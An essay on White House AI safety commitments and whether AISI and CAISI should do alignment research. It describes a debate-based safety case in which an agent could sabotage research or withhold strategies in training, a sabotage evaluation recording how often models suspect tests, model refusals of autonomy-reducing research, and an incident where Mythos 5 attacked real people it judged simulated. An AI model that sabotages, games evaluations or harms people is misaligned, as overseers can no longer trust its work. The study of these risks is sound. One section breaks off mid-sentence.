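The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework.

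On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with the White House's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. None of the deadlines requires the auditors to have completed any work.

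The order of these deadlines is awkward. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls they will assess. The board committee could also meet before the auditors report.

Neither the four measures nor the deadlines give CAISI a role. The accord allows for an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, and CAISI might fit the evaluator role, but the companies have since promised to "hire" an auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, so they may write the rules their own auditors apply.

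### What can a paid auditor establish?

METR has explained why nobody should call its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude audits. It METR|

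## Should the institutes do alignment research or keep to evaluation?

An institute that tests whether models are aligned has to do some alignment research, because nobody yet has a reliable way to run such a test. That is a good reason for AISI to study how to measure alignment. The case for inventing new training methods inside a government institute is weaker, since universities, nonprofits and companies do some of that work.

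### Who is on each side?

AISI has done both. *Our Research Agenda*, which AISI published in May 2025, covers measuring AI risks and finding solutions to them, including alignment. AISI's alignment team said it was doing this work because no known technical safeguard stays reliable once AI systems exceed human-level ability. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, called alignment urgent and under-resourced.

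The team started with honesty because a dishonest system could hide safety problems, and people could use an honest one for other alignment research with less fear of sabotage. The agenda adds that honesty wouldn't be enough, because an honest AI doing research can still be wrong.

CAISI's mandate, by contrast, concentrates on demonstrable risks and leaves out alignment research. The Institute for Progress likewise started from CAISI's assigned tasks when it estimated what the centre should cost.

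Irving once held a version of this view, and joined AISI to advise on policy instead of doing technical safety research. He has since changed his mind, but in *Reflections on AISI* he distinguishes AISI work that is good because the institute is part of the government from work that is good because it is an independent organisation full of talented people, and only the first kind needs a government institute.

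Irving and the other founders of the nonprofit Resolution have in effect taken a third position. They write that AI companies are the best place for some alignment problems, and that universities, nonprofits and other businesses are the best place for others. They don't list government institutes.

### A safety case based on debate

The alignment team's most detailed early work was a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A sketch can include evidence that nobody has yet, because its purpose is to find out what is missing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent slightly better than people at AI research. The agent works for 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, completes work that would take a person one or two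 weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

The agent could sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Ordinary training might not prevent this, because people who can't tell a sound paper from a subtly false one will reward both.

In debate, a second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's answer, a human judge decides which system won, and the developer rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a long piece of code, and the other says that one function gives the wrong result. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second replies that one step relies on a library that doesn't work as described. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second says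 the company uses a different version. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

The judge can be much weaker than the debaters because each debate follows only one line of argument. If every claim rests on ten smaller claims and the debate goes five levels deep, the judge considers only one of the 100,000 claims at the bottom. A debater who lies doesn't know which claim that will be, and a good opponent will steer the debate toward the weakest.

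Buhl and colleagues divide the safety case into four claims, all of which must hold:

| Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can | The system avoids some winning strategies, so training never reinforces them |
| A system that debates this well is rarely wrong | False arguments can win, or judges make consistent mistakes |
| The system stays as accurate in use as it was in training | New kinds of task change its behaviour |
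| A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | One error is enough, or errors add up across tasks |

For the third claim, the company would keep training the system by debate while using it. The fourth depends on how many harmful actions the agent can take in one run. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions in each 12-hour run and 0.1% of them are harmful, which makes 10 per run. If sabotaging a paper without anyone noticing takes 50 harmful actions, the agent would need five runs and a way to pass work from one to the next. The company resets the data centre to prevent the agent from passing work between runs.

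The argument therefore fails for a system that could cause a disaster with one action. Buhl and colleagues accept this limit, but hope people could use systems in safer settings to do the alignment research needed for more dangerous ones.

### How can an honest debater lose?

An honest debater can lose to an obfuscated argument, which contains a mistake that neither debater can find. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A computer can quickly show that it isn't, but finding its divisors may take far too long. The debater splits the possible divisors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no actual divisor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater has to choose one to challenge, and will almost certainly choose a true one and lose.

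In this case the judge could run the quick test instead, but many research questions have no quick test. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that the problem had arisen in experiments with human debaters.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a version with different rules, called prover-estimator debate. The first debater, the prover, still divides its claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then choose an estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

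In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9999% chance of containing no divisor. Unless the prover knows where the divisor is, it can't show that any estimate is wrong by more than a tiny amount. But a million tiny doubts add up to a serious doubt about the original claim, so the prover loses.

These rules also reject some true claims. Even if the number were prime, the prover would lose with the million-range argument. It would need an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates change slightly, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. The prover needs only one stable argument, but some true claims may not have any. The system would then be less useful, though it wouldn't be rewarded for lying.

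The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and a revised version from July 2026 explains the change. Under the new definition, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since improved the rules. The second debater can now either choose a smaller claim to challenge or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose the first debater says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when most of the 99 don't. At most 49 papers can support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. If the second debater picks one of the 66 at random, the chance of finding a false claim is at least one in four, and ten independent tries would find one at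 least 94% of the time. If the first debater says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, one false claim could change the result, so the second debater can object that the argument is too sensitive.

Under the new rules, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the old rules guaranteed this only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better on the same problems unless researchers make assumptions about how human judges decide.

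### What remains unproved

Nobody knows how to show that training has taught a model to debate as well as it can. Training can reinforce only the strategies that a model tries, so a misaligned model might withhold a strong counterargument from people by never using it in training. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap. They suggest several ways to detect such withholding, but none is ready to use.

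The proofs also depend on good judges. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but shared biases won't. AISI's alignment team suggested assuming that people are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions. The outcome of a debate would then have to be "uncertain" whenever mistakes on that fraction could change the answer.

People can't judge every debate in a large training run, so the sketch relies on an AI model that imitates them. That may be a weak point, given the finding stated in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that most positive results for debate come from experiments in which the judge couldn't see material that the debaters had. Those experiments show that debate can pass on information, but not that it helps a judge who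 has all the information and can't follow the reasoning.

Some knowledge may not suit debate. An experienced researcher can often tell that a project will fail without being able to prove it step by step. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), AI systems may outperform people mainly because they have learned facts people haven't, and less because they can do more computation. But the theory behind debate mostly deals with computation.

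*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater could follow the rules and still cause harm by revealing information that it shouldn't. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. Their sketch was still useful research because it divided a vague question into problems that other people could work on.

### Models that suspect a test

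*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. A separate copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the results the assistant's software tools returned.

The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the method, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the research could change or replace the assistant. To make the tests convincing, they copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

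They found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some possible attempts, but people who read a sample found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would reduce a model's autonomy.

The researchers also recorded how often the two models mentioned unprompted that they might be in a test:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
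|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Opus 4.5 seemed less suspicious than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, but it was slightly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked the models to do so. It may have noticed tests as often and mentioned them less, so counting these mentions is a poor way to measure suspicion.

Souly and colleagues used records of AISI staff working with Claude Code as examples of real use, then recreated the same ordinary tasks in their simulation. The best model could tell the records from the simulations only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But all the models they compared rated the sabotage tests as more artificial than real use. Since the simulation itself was fairly convincing, the subject matter probably revealed that they were tests. That is hard to fix, because companies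 may not yet give models such sensitive work.

Suppose a model would sabotage 5% of real tasks but never does so when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, an evaluator who ran 200 tests would almost certainly catch it. If it suspected 90% of the tests, only 20 would measure its normal behaviour, and the evaluator would have about a 36% chance of seeing no sabotage. A clean result would mean little unless the evaluator knew how often the model suspected a test and how that changed its behaviour.

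Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In AISI's July 2026 incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies.

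Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Otherwise developers could dismiss almost any bad result as play-acting. But evaluators still need to know what a good result means. To find out, they have to make tests more realistic, study how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and look for signs of suspicion that it doesn't write down. Most alignment researchers would consider this work part of their field.

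The problem is getting more urgent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

### Does alignment research take too much from testing?

Supporters of an evaluation-only institute can argue that an institute that can't safely run its main tests clearly has a use for more engineers. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that several teams then worked on security, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and that AISI was able to resume most of its testing only around the end of September.

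But moving alignment theorists to network security probably wouldn't have helped much, and alignment researchers did help by investigating why the model behaved as it did. The projects also seem small. Four people, two of whom also had jobs elsewhere, wrote the debate sketch, and five wrote the sabotage study. Five people would be at most 5% of AISI's technical staff but about a fifth of CAISI's whole staff, so the argument that staff are scarce is much stronger for CAISI.

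Weaker access is a problem for evaluation as well as alignment research. In the sabotage study, AISI could read the Anthropic models' full written reasoning but not GPT-5's. A company can also look for suspicion inside its own models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2. The debate proofs needed no access to any model, so if access were all that mattered, AISI should do more theory and leave tests of alignment to companies. But companies shouldn't be the only judges of whether their own models are aligned, so AISI should test alignment too.

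Ministers can also easily explain to the public why a government tests dangerous products. It is harder to explain why a security institute is trying to prove theorems about debates between machines, particularly when Irving says that no single approach to alignment is all that likely to work. Governments do pay for a lot of research that may fail, but usually through universities and research councils.

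### Can AISI judge methods it helped invent?

Irving introduced debate in a 2018 paper with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later went to CAISI and Anthropic respectively. If Anthropic had based a safety case on debate while Irving was at AISI, one of the method's inventors would have been running the company, and the other two would have been at the institutes best placed to check its work. This could have weakened the check even if everyone acted honestly, because people who have spent years on an idea tend to see its problems as fixable.

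AISI has shown signs of a milder bias. It admitted that its list of problems for outside researchers had much more detail on debate and related methods, partly because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. It promised to develop the other areas further, and the projects it later funded were more varied, including work on economics and training algorithms.

The error in the debate theorem is a better test. Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case before the new debate rules had been published, and said they believed the rules avoided obfuscated arguments. Three academics from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin later found and fixed the mistake. A government reviewer who had accepted the first version as evidence would have relied on a faulty proof.

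AISI can manage this conflict without abandoning the research. It could publish its alignment methods, as it did with debate, and keep anyone who helped develop a method from reviewing a safety case that uses it. In any case, Irving and several of his colleagues have since left for Resolution.

### Would anyone else do the work?

The main argument for alignment research in government is that companies neglect slow or theoretical work. Resolution's founders say that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They had worked alongside those companies for years, but they were also trying to attract people and money to an alternative when they said this.

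The history of debate only partly supports them. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, who co-wrote the prover-estimator debate paper, work at Google DeepMind. Brown-Cohen also co-wrote the improved version with academics from Texas and Berkeley and nobody from AISI. So at least one company pays for this kind of theory, and the research continued after Irving left the government. AISI wasn't indispensable to the research, though it may have helped it start sooner.

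AISI's work on control is stronger evidence for starting before companies do. Irving recalls that when AISI began studying how to restrain systems that might be misaligned, no developer had such measures, so researchers had to simulate the defences before they could attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun using AI systems to monitor their agents. It isn't clear how much AISI influenced them. But its researchers already had experience with the problem when there were real defences to test, whereas an institute that had waited for those defences would have had to gain that experience in a hurry.

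### Who can judge a safety case?

Buhl and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all committed to producing safety cases or similar documents for more dangerous future systems. A government that receives one needs people who can find what it leaves out. Someone who has tried to write a debate safety case will immediately ask whether the model might have avoided some strategies during training, a question that might not occur to someone who has only run hacking tests.

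Not every reviewer should be an alignment researcher, though. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases, including AISI's, have moved away from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards from a system's design onwards, whereas AI researchers have tended to write one to justify a system that already exists. If AISI's own researchers set the standard, they may teach companies to write convincing arguments about the wrong things.

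AISI has some protection against this. Its autonomous systems team has borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as tracing a possible accident back through all the failures that could cause it. A good review panel would include an alignment researcher, a safety engineer and someone whose job is to attack the argument.

### Funding, setting problems and studying measurement

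An institute can also fund alignment research elsewhere, as AISI did through the Alignment Project. It is then freer to judge the results, but choosing between proposals is still difficult without staff who understand the subject.

Setting research problems takes fewer resources than solving them. The alignment team planned to use safety-case sketches to find gaps, then turn the gaps into questions that specialists in established fields could answer. This is a sound idea. For instance, how to construct proofs that cover debaters with limited computing power is a clear question for complexity theorists, who don't need to know anything about AISI or its tests. But the quality of the list of questions depends on a few good researchers, and the list will go out of date if they leave and nobody replaces them.

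Research on how to measure alignment best fits what AISI already does. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the Alignment Project's list of problems, calls for tests of work that people can't easily judge and tests involving models that might try to deceive their evaluators. AISI has unreleased models to try such tests on. It also has records of its staff using AI, and these records made the sabotage study more realistic. Its recent work on the July incident and on monitoring also falls into this category.

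The institute would still be judging its own inventions, and a team that designs a test may overlook its faults. But a test is much easier for another evaluator to check than a theory of training. CAISI, for example, could run AISI's sabotage tests on the same models with scenarios of its own. That would take a few people a few weeks and wouldn't require an alignment team.
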